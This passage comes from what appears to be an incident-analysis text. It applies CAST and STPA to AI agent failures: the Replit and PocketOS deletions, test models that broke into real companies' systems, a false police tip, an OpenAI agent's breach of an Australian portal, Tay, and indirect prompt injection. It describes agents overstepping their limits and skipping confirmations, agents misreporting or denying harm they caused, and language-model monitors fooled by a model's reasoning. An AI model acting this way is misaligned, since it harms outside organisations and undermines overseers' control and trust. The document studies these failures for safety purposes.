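Crane wrote his post while his customers were struggling, and he had already contacted lawyers. Lemkin was posting for a large audience, and according to The Stack he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Neither fact makes them dishonest. Both are good witnesses to what they saw on their screens and how it affected them, but they are less reliable about what happened inside other companies' systems. Crane, for example, feared that his recent data was lost for good, which proved wrong within about a day.

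The companies' accounts need checking too. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has "all their data" back, and Crane publicly welcomed the recovery, but The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches the one in the old copy PocketOS first restored, so the outlet may have been describing the situation before Railway's recovery. A count of bookings by date would show whether the gap remained afterward.

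Retellings add further errors. NDTV reports that Replit's agent deleted a code base, but it deleted a database. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions a 30-hour outage. That figure apparently comes from Crane's remark that Railway had given him no answer for 30 hours, though by then his customers were already working from the old copy. Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with recovering Lemkin's data, but Lemkin's posts suggest that he ran the rollback himself.

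Records that the companies probably hold could answer most of the open questions:

| Question | Record to check |
|---|---|
| Which command emptied Lemkin's database, and when? | Replit's database log |
| What had Lemkin told the agent just before? | The full conversation and the system prompt |
| How many records did he lose? | The database before the deletion and after the restore |
| What could Crane's token do, and who chose its scope? | Railway's record of its creation |
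| Did Cursor ask anyone to approve the request? | Cursor's session log and PocketOS's settings |

Users can destroy some of this evidence while repairing the damage. A Replit rollback returns the agent's conversation to the earlier checkpoint along with the code. Users can move forward again to the later checkpoints, but once they make new changes, those checkpoints belong to a separate branch of the history. Anyone who expects an investigation should therefore copy the conversation and logs before rolling back.

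## Developers' incident reports: agents that acted on outside systems in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were running for their own training, tests or internal use entered or misused other organizations' systems. The developers had logs of the agents' actions, and the affected organizations generally learned of the incidents from the developer. Lemkin and Crane, by contrast, could see what they had lost but not what had happened inside the companies behind their agents. The analysis below reconstructs the 2026 incidents from public records, mainly Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports.

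### Four tests that reached real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents that each began with a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

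| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it described the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company, took user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
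| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognized the company's name and stopped |

The losses are the stolen data, the deleted account and the cost of cleaning up. The hazard is that a model told to attack can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to be attacked. The constraint is that the model must attack only machines set aside for the exercise. If it reaches anything else, staff must notice and stop the run.

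They had time to do so, because the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but nobody was watching for this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had intruded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI called the event, which followed related behavior in May, a failure of both alignment and security. Anthropic then searched its own records and found the first three incidents within two days. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August.

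### One company in three roles

In the pharmacy example, the developer, the operator and the user were different parties. Here Anthropic trained the model, wrote its prompt and set its task. An outside partner, Irregular, built the test environment.

| Component | What it controlled | What it could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as developer | Training, and which version to test | Results of earlier tests |
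| Anthropic as operator and user | The prompt, the filters, starting and stopping a run | Full transcripts, of which it usually reviewed a sample afterward |
| Irregular | The test network | Network logs |
| Model | Commands to any machine it could reach | The output of each command |
| Outside organization | Only its own defenses | Its own logs, with no notice of a test |

Anthropic's staff were the test's developer, operator and user at once, so if they were wrong about the environment, no other party was there to contradict them. PocketOS's customers complained on the first morning, but a test has no customers to report that something has gone wrong. The outside organizations had no authority over the run and did not know it existed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organizations the company had reached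 by then had not detected the activity.

The losses also occurred in an unusual part of the control structure, the testing that developers do before release to protect the public. The risk to outsiders at this stage is easy to overlook, and Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The configuration of the environment was therefore the only barrier left.

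### A false belief shared by staff and model

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. An investigator would first ask what each company thought the other had agreed to do, but Anthropic has not published this.

The staff passed their mistake on to the model through the prompt. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, so it gives the model no guidance if it is false. Anthropic now asks its partners to use constraints such as "You should not access the internet", which apply whether or not the connection is open. The original prompts also did not state which systems were in scope.

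Several kinds of feedback could have corrected the belief. The simplest was to try to connect to the internet from the test machines before each run. Someone could also have watched the network logs or set an alert for connections to outside addresses.

The model itself could have reported a problem if it had had a reliable way to do so. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and also entered a stranger's system. The internal research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that run with an explicit option to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

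The model also had better evidence about the connection than the staff did. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the output of each command from its incident separately, it judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, however, it clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It usually interpreted new evidence as part of the simulation, and even treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors.

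In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that claim because it relied on what the model wrote about itself. The company had since replayed key moments with altered evidence. At one of these moments, Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real internet and about 88% with them. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

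An analyst should therefore record two flaws for Mythos 5. It misunderstood its situation, and correcting the misunderstanding often did not change its behavior. Better feedback would have fixed only the misunderstanding.

Opus 4.7 lacked information about permission. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was a legitimate target because its site was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional one. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.

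A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that the hazard can arise without the false statement about the internet. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

### How Anthropic chose the version it tested

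Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

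The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior, though it has found no single root cause. The decision resembles OpenAI's launch of the flattering version of GPT-4o, when a clear preference among users also outweighed a faint warning. The choice was understandable given what the staff knew. Their tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits, so they could not tell from the small drop in scores how the model would behave in one.

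### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

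In the best-documented case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they did not rule out submitting forms.

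Unlike in the hacking tests, the staff knew that the websites were real. They seem to have wrongly assumed that the list of prohibitions covered everything harmful. Someone writing such a list thinks of purchases and deleted files. Submitting a form looks harmless on most pages, but on some it can mislead a murder investigation. Because the pages were random, nobody would have checked which kind the model would encounter.

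Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviors the company reported were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This explanation does not fit the false tip very well, because the model had no obstacle to get around. It made up a task and completed it without violating the literal wording of its instructions. Training the model to give up sooner might not have helped, but software that blocked every form submission would have.

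The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. That limited the harm but also gave the police little chance of noticing it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Until then, neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the false tip, though both had a record of it. The police heard about it on October 7 and called the delay "unacceptable".

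### OpenAI's agent on Australian government websites

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, 2026). *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (CNA, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The task was harmless, so an analyst cannot attribute the breach to an instruction to hack. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four agencies were affected in June.

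Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline with three separate delays. OpenAI did not find the activity until mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not tell Services Australia until September 10, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The agency read the email the next day, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The government disclosed the breach on September 24.

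Each delay needs a different remedy. Monitoring would shorten the first. The second occurred because OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, which probably seemed responsible. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings. With a deadline for a first notice, however incomplete, it would not have to decide during an incident whether to wait. The government was partly responsible for the third delay, but a routine inbox is a poor place to report a breach, and both sides needed a contact who could act on the report.

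OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Anthropic said at the same hearing that it had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems in its own review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

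### Remedies that depend on someone noticing

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. OpenAI's new measures include a review before staff begin using a model, as well as mechanisms for halting a run.

| Remedy | Flaw it addresses | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in Anthropic's internal tests | Agents acting on real websites, as in Philadelphia | In the four hacking tests, staff already thought access was off |
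| A check of the environment before every test | The untested belief behind those four incidents | Outside partners have to carry it out |
| A live monitor that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person | Nobody was watching long runs | Anthropic designed it after the incidents, so a new kind of failure might escape it |
| Scope stated as instructions | Prompts that set no limits | The effect fades during a long run |
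| OpenAI's halt mechanisms | Runs that continue after something goes wrong | Someone must notice first, which took about eight weeks in the Australian case |
| OpenAI's review before internal use | Staff using a model whose risks nobody has examined | The Australian access happened earlier, in training and evaluation |

The check before every test is the most valuable for the hacking incidents, because it compares what staff believe about the network with the real network. Written limits on which systems the model may touch are weaker. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to touch only the listed systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

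Monitors can go wrong in the same way as the staff and the model. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the reasoning it read described everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A monitor is more useful if it gets its information from a source other than the model's reasoning, such as the network.

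Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, since models that can't reach their target tend to look for another one. Its list of practices does not include giving the model a working way to give up. Adding one would take little effort, and two of the four incidents began after a target became unreachable.

### How far the companies' reports can be trusted

A developer can establish the sequence of events better than anyone else, because it has every command and can rerun the model from any point. It can also search for other cases. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed a set of transcripts, and the January incident came to light while staff were assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious as the four. Outsiders cannot tell whether the larger search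 missed anything too, though METR is in a better position to judge because its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it.

The early interpretations are more doubtful than the dates. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. In later replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Corrections like this, which Anthropic published itself, are a good reason to take its later report more seriously, and also a reason not to base a CAST analysis on a company's first statement.

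Neither company's account can replace the records of the people affected. Anthropic withheld the names of most organizations, partly at their request, so an outside analyst can't ask them how the intrusion affected them. The Australian case is easier to check because ministers released the email OpenAI sent the agency on September 10, which an analyst can compare with the fuller account the company published 18 days later.

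## Security reports and incident collections: hostile users and injected content

Security researchers mostly study cases in which an outsider tries to make an agent misbehave, which did not happen in the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. Their records are reports on product vulnerabilities, company statements after an attack, and collections that sort incidents by cause. The case analyses below are reconstructed from such public records.

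### Treating an attack as a control problem

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA that the drone exercise used. The paper shifts the analyst's attention from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. STPA-Sec follows the same steps as ordinary STPA until the end, when the analyst asks how an attacker could fake, block or alter the commands and feedback.

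Attackers used Stuxnet, a computer worm, to damage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The worm violated the constraint that the centrifuges must never spin above a maximum speed. A faulty sensor or a mistaken command could also have made them spin too fast, and a mechanical limiter would have protected them in all three cases.

After an attack, an analyst using CAST can also ask which constraint went unenforced and why. The company can usually find out how its controls let the attack through, even if it never learns the attacker's motive.

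*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) relays criticism that the original STPA-Sec gives no guidance on deliberate attacks, leaves out data that does not directly control the process, and cannot properly cover confidentiality. Confidentiality matters for language models because attackers often want data. An analyst can partly make up for this gap by listing leaks among the losses, as Doshi and colleagues did for their calendar assistant, and by tracing where private data goes.

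### Three ways to draw the users who attacked Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would become smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Musk later gave a similar explanation for Grok's praise of him, blaming "adversarial prompting". Neowin adds that users could tell Tay to repeat their words.

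The hazard is that Tay publishes hateful text under Microsoft's name, and the constraint is that it must not do so, no matter what users write. An analyst still has to decide where to place hostile users in the diagram.

The hostile users could be modeled as controllers above Tay, with "repeat after me" as a control action. This shows how much authority Microsoft had given strangers, any of whom could dictate a post. If Tay learned from conversations as Microsoft described, the users also did some of a training team's work. The obvious remedy is to take that authority away. But CAST's questions about a controller's responsibilities and reasons are not useful here, because the users had no responsibility for Microsoft's constraint and understood Tay well enough to get the result they wanted. Better feedback would not have stopped them.

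If the analyst instead treats the users as a disturbance from outside the boundary, like a crosswind during a landing, Microsoft can't explain the failure by blaming them. Hostile users were certain to turn up on a public site, so they count among the worst-case conditions. But unlike a crosswind, Tay's users could respond to corrections, because they could see which messages worked and send more of them. If Microsoft had blocked word-for-word repetition, they would probably have tried something else, and an analyst who treats them as a crosswind may not expect that.

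An analyst can also model the users as having their own control structure, in which the goal is an offensive post, the control actions are messages and the feedback is Tay's public replies. This suggests further remedies, such as holding back doubtful replies for review so that hostile users learn less about what works, and testing every remedy against people who are trying to get around it. However, an outside analyst has to guess how many users acted together and what they wanted, and the investigation may become a search for culprits. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes a similar tradeoff between STPA-Sec, which is strong on social and organizational factors, and a rival method called CHASSIS, which focuses more on what attackers might do.

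For a CAST of Tay, it seems best to assume hostile users when writing the constraint, draw their commands as real arrows, and use their separate control structure to test the recommendations. Microsoft should stay at the center of the analysis, and later events support this. The company apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* quotes its promise to bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Five days after the apology, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs. Microsoft needed a control over what could connect a test version to the public account, because anticipating users' intent would not have prevented the release.

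### Feedback that carries commands

Tay's users gave it orders through the channel meant for their messages, whereas injected content reaches a model through material it reads, such as a web page or an email that an agent opens. In a control structure diagram, this text is feedback and belongs on an upward arrow. If the text contains an order and the model follows it, a stranger has gained a control action that the diagram does not show.

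David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. In CAST's terms, the language model's process model in the recruiter example is wrong about who is giving the instructions.

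Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by marking input so that the database can never run it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Several parts of the control structure can still help to keep outside text and instructions apart:

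| Component | What it can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to give outside text no authority | Makes obedience less likely but creates no boundary |
| Operator | Mark outside text as data | The model may ignore the marks |
| Operator | Keep powerful tools away from an agent that reads strangers' text | The agent becomes less useful |
| Tool permissions | Refuse calls that outside text may have influenced | The software must track where text came from |
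| User | Confirm important actions | People tire of requests and may not see what prompted them |

David C recommends focusing on withholding tools and refusing tool calls, since these still work when the model has been fooled. A discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista led to a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarize it but not pay an invoice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise holds that careful design may keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable.

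David C also advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers often need several attempts, and possibly to log everything the model receives and produces. An investigator would need the same logs to find out which channel an instruction came through.

In 2025, the security company Check Point reported a weakness in Cursor, the coding application in the PocketOS case, that involved a tool changing after the user had approved it. An agent learns what a tool does partly from a description written by the tool's supplier, so changing that description can change the agent's behavior. The user's approval is then based on an outdated process model, as was the kitchenware shop's trust in a model that the developer had replaced under the same name.

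Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the situation offline. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when software compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description with the approved fingerprint at every call. The check doesn't require anyone to judge the supplier's motives, because any update to the description, innocent or not, changes the fingerprint.

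### An escalation after an ordinary post

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in which the outside text was not hostile. A University of Cincinnati lab used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted command-line access. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work.

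The head of the lab asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the head of the lab decided not to install it. The reviewing agent then sent the main agent a message to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged it.

About six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started installing it in the same turn.

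The installer paused for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips that step. This added 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system refused. The head of the lab told the agent to stop twelve minutes after the exchange began.

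Most of the controls that failed were text. One guideline for the agent was to ask about anything uncertain, another was to be resourceful before asking, and neither covered installing software. The reviewing agent could send a message but could not block an installation. It found and removed the machine-wide package the next day but missed the 107 new folders and the damaged registry, which a forensic review found days after the incident.

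If a criminal had written the thread to get the tool installed, the same controls would have failed in the same way. The main remedy would still be software that blocks installations until a person explicitly approves them, and that keeps an earlier refusal in force. The thread included installation commands for human readers to copy. A harmless post can count as injected content if the term means text that a model treats as an instruction although nobody with authority gave it. Cuadros and Maiga prefer a separate, provisional label, "ambient persuasion", for ordinary content that precedes an unauthorized action.

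The same control structure can be used to analyze an attack or an accident, but the difference matters more after the loss. An attacker would probably have made the tool itself harmful, and would look for another way in once the lab had closed this one. The lab would therefore have to test its fix more harshly, search more widely for damage, including stolen data, and perhaps call the police.

The thread may not have caused the installation. Getting the tool had already been one of the agent's goals that day, and Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that the agent may have returned to it. Cuadros built the system and took part in the events, but the timeline comes mainly from logs, so it is better supported than Lemkin's or Crane's account. The agent's explanations changed with the questioning. Unprompted, it reported that the process had failed because a dependency was missing. It described breaking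 the rules only in a structured interview.

### Whether this excuses attackers and careless users

An analysis that traces attacks and accidents to the same missing controls can seem to excuse the people involved. Users deliberately fed Tay hate speech, and a stricter manager might say that the head of the lab should have answered more carefully.

CAST is not used to decide punishment, so users can be fully to blame for what they wrote while Microsoft is responsible for letting them dictate its posts. Microsoft's statement about a coordinated effort may well have been true, but it gave the company's engineers little idea of what to fix. Similarly, if the lab's only remedy were to choose words more carefully, the agent could still install software after the next ambiguous reply.

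The objection is right that intent can affect which controls work. Banning accounts, suing people and prosecuting them are also control actions, and they can deter an attacker but not an accident. An analyst who treats every attacker as a natural hazard will overlook these actions. For example, Twitter's power to suspend accounts belongs in Tay's control structure, although a ban usually comes after the first bad post and a determined user can open another account. Blaming "the system" can also leave nobody responsible. An analyst using CAST avoids this only by completing its last part and naming someone to carry out each recommendation.

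### Counting the incidents that had an attacker

How often attackers are involved affects which controls a company should pay for first. Wang and colleagues gathered 253 incidents with AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept 199 that they had verified and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. The share with an attacker depends almost entirely on the kind of report:

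| Kind of report | Incidents | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in real use | 72 | 10 (14%) |
| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | 89 | 88 (99%) |
| Developers' evaluations and reports on attack campaigns | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| All | 199 | 109 (55%) |

Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm. Security researchers demonstrate attacks because they look for attacks. In most of the 62 cases of real harm without an attacker, an agent was doing its task and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site.

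The count of 62 accidents among 72 incidents may still overstate the share of accidents. Someone whose database disappears will notice and may post about it, but the victim of a quiet data theft may never find out. Wang and colleagues also excluded incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, which removes many crimes by definition. If they excluded 20 such cases of real harm (an invented number), adding them back would raise the share of incidents with an attacker from 14% to 33%.

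Mislabeling is a smaller concern. Another AI model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if the first labels were wrong in all six other cases, and in the same direction, between 56 and 68 incidents would have had no attacker.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar and HN, 2026), a broader collection with a very different makeup, lists 487 records from 2022 onward and counts 92 of them (19%) as safety failures without an adversary. Many of the records are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated before anyone was harmed. Kumar and HN warn that the share of records with actual harm reflects how they compiled the collection, not the risk of using agents.

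*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) codes 62 failures of AI agents, coincidentally the same number as Wang and colleagues. It does not record whether there was an attacker, but attacks are probably common in the collection, because demonstrated exploits were eligible and the most frequent descriptions include prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The size of the collection also depended on what counted as an agent, and the total rose from 50 to 62 after a second AI model screened the candidates.

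Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest layer of control that could have stopped it. By this rule, 52 of the 62 failures belong to the design of the single agent and only 2 to human supervision. If secondary layers count as well, supervision played a part in 43. They acknowledge that the rule produces much of this difference, because a better-designed agent could have prevented most failures of supervision too. The figure of 43 is also uncertain, because when two AI models coded the same reports, the secondary layers they named overlapped by only 17% on average.

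Wang and colleagues classify each incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. Both rules make incidents easier to count but focus attention on the agent, while CAST also examines the people who gave it the task and the access. An analyst can still search the collections for earlier incidents like the one under investigation and ask the company whether it knew about them.

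## Controlled replications: treating model behavior as a propensity

Incident collections record what an agent did on one occasion. Because a language model's output varies, the same agent might act differently if given the same prompt again. A report that an agent deleted a database therefore doesn't show whether it would do so in one session in a thousand or in most of them. The rate matters when testing a fix, because if the mistake is rare, a few successful sessions afterward are very little evidence that the fix worked.

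A *propensity* is the probability that a given model behaves in a given way in a given setting. Estimating one takes many runs. In 2026, several researchers published such runs for agents that had failed.

### Why identical requests leave different traces

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send email, manage a calendar and run commands on its user's computer. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it one task at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each task. Although they fixed everything they could control, the traces the agent left on the disk differed from run to run. For example, when they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file.

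They distinguish three sources of this variation. The model samples its output, so it can reason differently and choose different tools for the same prompt. The software assembles the model's input from memory files and other documents, which change over time. Outside services also respond differently depending on when the agent contacts them. Because of the last two sources, a model could behave differently from one day to the next even without random sampling.

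Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same each time, while the agent's reasoning, tool choices and notes to itself varied. OpenClaw records each tool call with its result, so an investigator can usually establish what the agent did. The model's exact input is harder to recover, because OpenClaw does not store the full text the model received at each step, and the source files may have changed since. Gruber and Hilgert add that even a complete set of inputs could not guarantee a single explanation, because the model might have responded differently to the same inputs.

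### Rebuilding an incident with and without the suspected cause

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim about cause and test it by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports, check them against the most detailed source available and build two offline copies of each incident. The *incident condition* contains the feature of the environment that the report blames, such as a shared database. The *matched control* is the same except that this feature is missing. (They call the feature a "hazard". In STAMP's terms, it is closer to a flaw in the controls.)

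For a given model, the effect of the suspected cause is

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm and H is the blamed feature. The "do" means that the experimenters put the feature in or take it out themselves, instead of comparing environments that happen to differ. If an agent causes harm in 9 of 30 runs with the feature and in none of 30 without it, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the control matters because some tasks cause harm whether or not the feature is there.

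Before testing any model, the system runs a deliberately reckless script in both copies. The script must cause the harm in the incident condition but not in the control. After each real run, ordinary code inspects the files, payments or sent messages to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own report doesn't count because it can be unreliable. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

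The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models from four companies on them, usually three times per condition. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs in the incident condition and in at most 1% of control runs. This difference is strong evidence that the blamed features matter in the rebuilt environments.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the harm at least once, with at least one model, in 89% of the 108 replications. The five current models reproduced it in only about half. Most of the rest required an older or weaker model, or a change to the replication, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the original report had left out.

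### The Replit deletion as a rate

In the rebuilt version of the Replit incident, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. According to the project's notes, testing and the live site share a database. The test setup recreates one of that database's tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

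Agents lost the data in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, but the incident rate is an average over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, lost nothing in 60 further sessions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the data in one of three. Most of the losses apparently came from the Gemini and DeepSeek models. No single model is known to lose the data half the time, so the average would be misleading as a description of current models in general.

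Runs without harm are also weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues therefore report a 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the result. For n runs without harm, the bound is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which gives 20% for 15 runs, 11% for 30, and 6% for the 60 sessions with GPT-5.6-luna.

The same experiments can test a recommendation. On the replications where each model had failed most often, repeating the rule in the user's message still left harm in 67% to 80% of sessions, so a twelfth warning from Lemkin would probably have helped little. A note after each tool's output worked better if it named both the danger and the consequence. Such a note cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though other models still caused harm in up to 62%. When a simulated user had to confirm important actions, agents caused no harm in any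 of 135 sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of its 27 tasks.

### Separating what an agent tries from what the environment allows

A harm rate does not show how the harm came about. Two agents can have the same rate when one often tries something forbidden and nearly always fails, while the other rarely tries it but always succeeds. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) distinguishes these cases by dividing a run into attempts.

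Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways. The agent completes the task within its limits (with probability s), stops safely, for example by reporting that the task is impossible (g), or has an effect outside its limits (e). Otherwise it tries again until it has used up its budget of attempts. The probability of an escape on any one attempt is

e = a · b

where a is the probability that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. Suppose e is 0.01. The agent may be trying forbidden actions 10% of the time in an environment that blocks nine out of ten of them, or 1% of the time in an environment that blocks nothing. The first case calls mainly for work on the model, and the second for tool permissions.

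Small probabilities add up over a run. Take an agent with ten attempts, a 1% chance of completing the task on each and a 1% chance of escaping (e = s = 0.01), and assume it never stops by itself. The run continues past each attempt with probability 0.98, so the chance of an escape within ten attempts is

(0.01 / 0.02) × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.09

If completion and escape each have a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of escape is about 45%. With unlimited attempts, it would be 50% in both cases, because completion and escape are equally likely to come first. An operator can also use the risk it accepts to set a limit on attempts. To keep the chance of escape below 5% in the first case, it can allow at most five attempts.

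The formula shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. If the agent can't complete the task, s is zero, and if it also can't stop, it will eventually escape as long as e stays above zero. OpenAI's data on the Hugging Face intrusion fit this pattern. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident, 11 of the 35 agents that could not finish their task posted requests for help on such a board, while none of the agents that could finish opened it.

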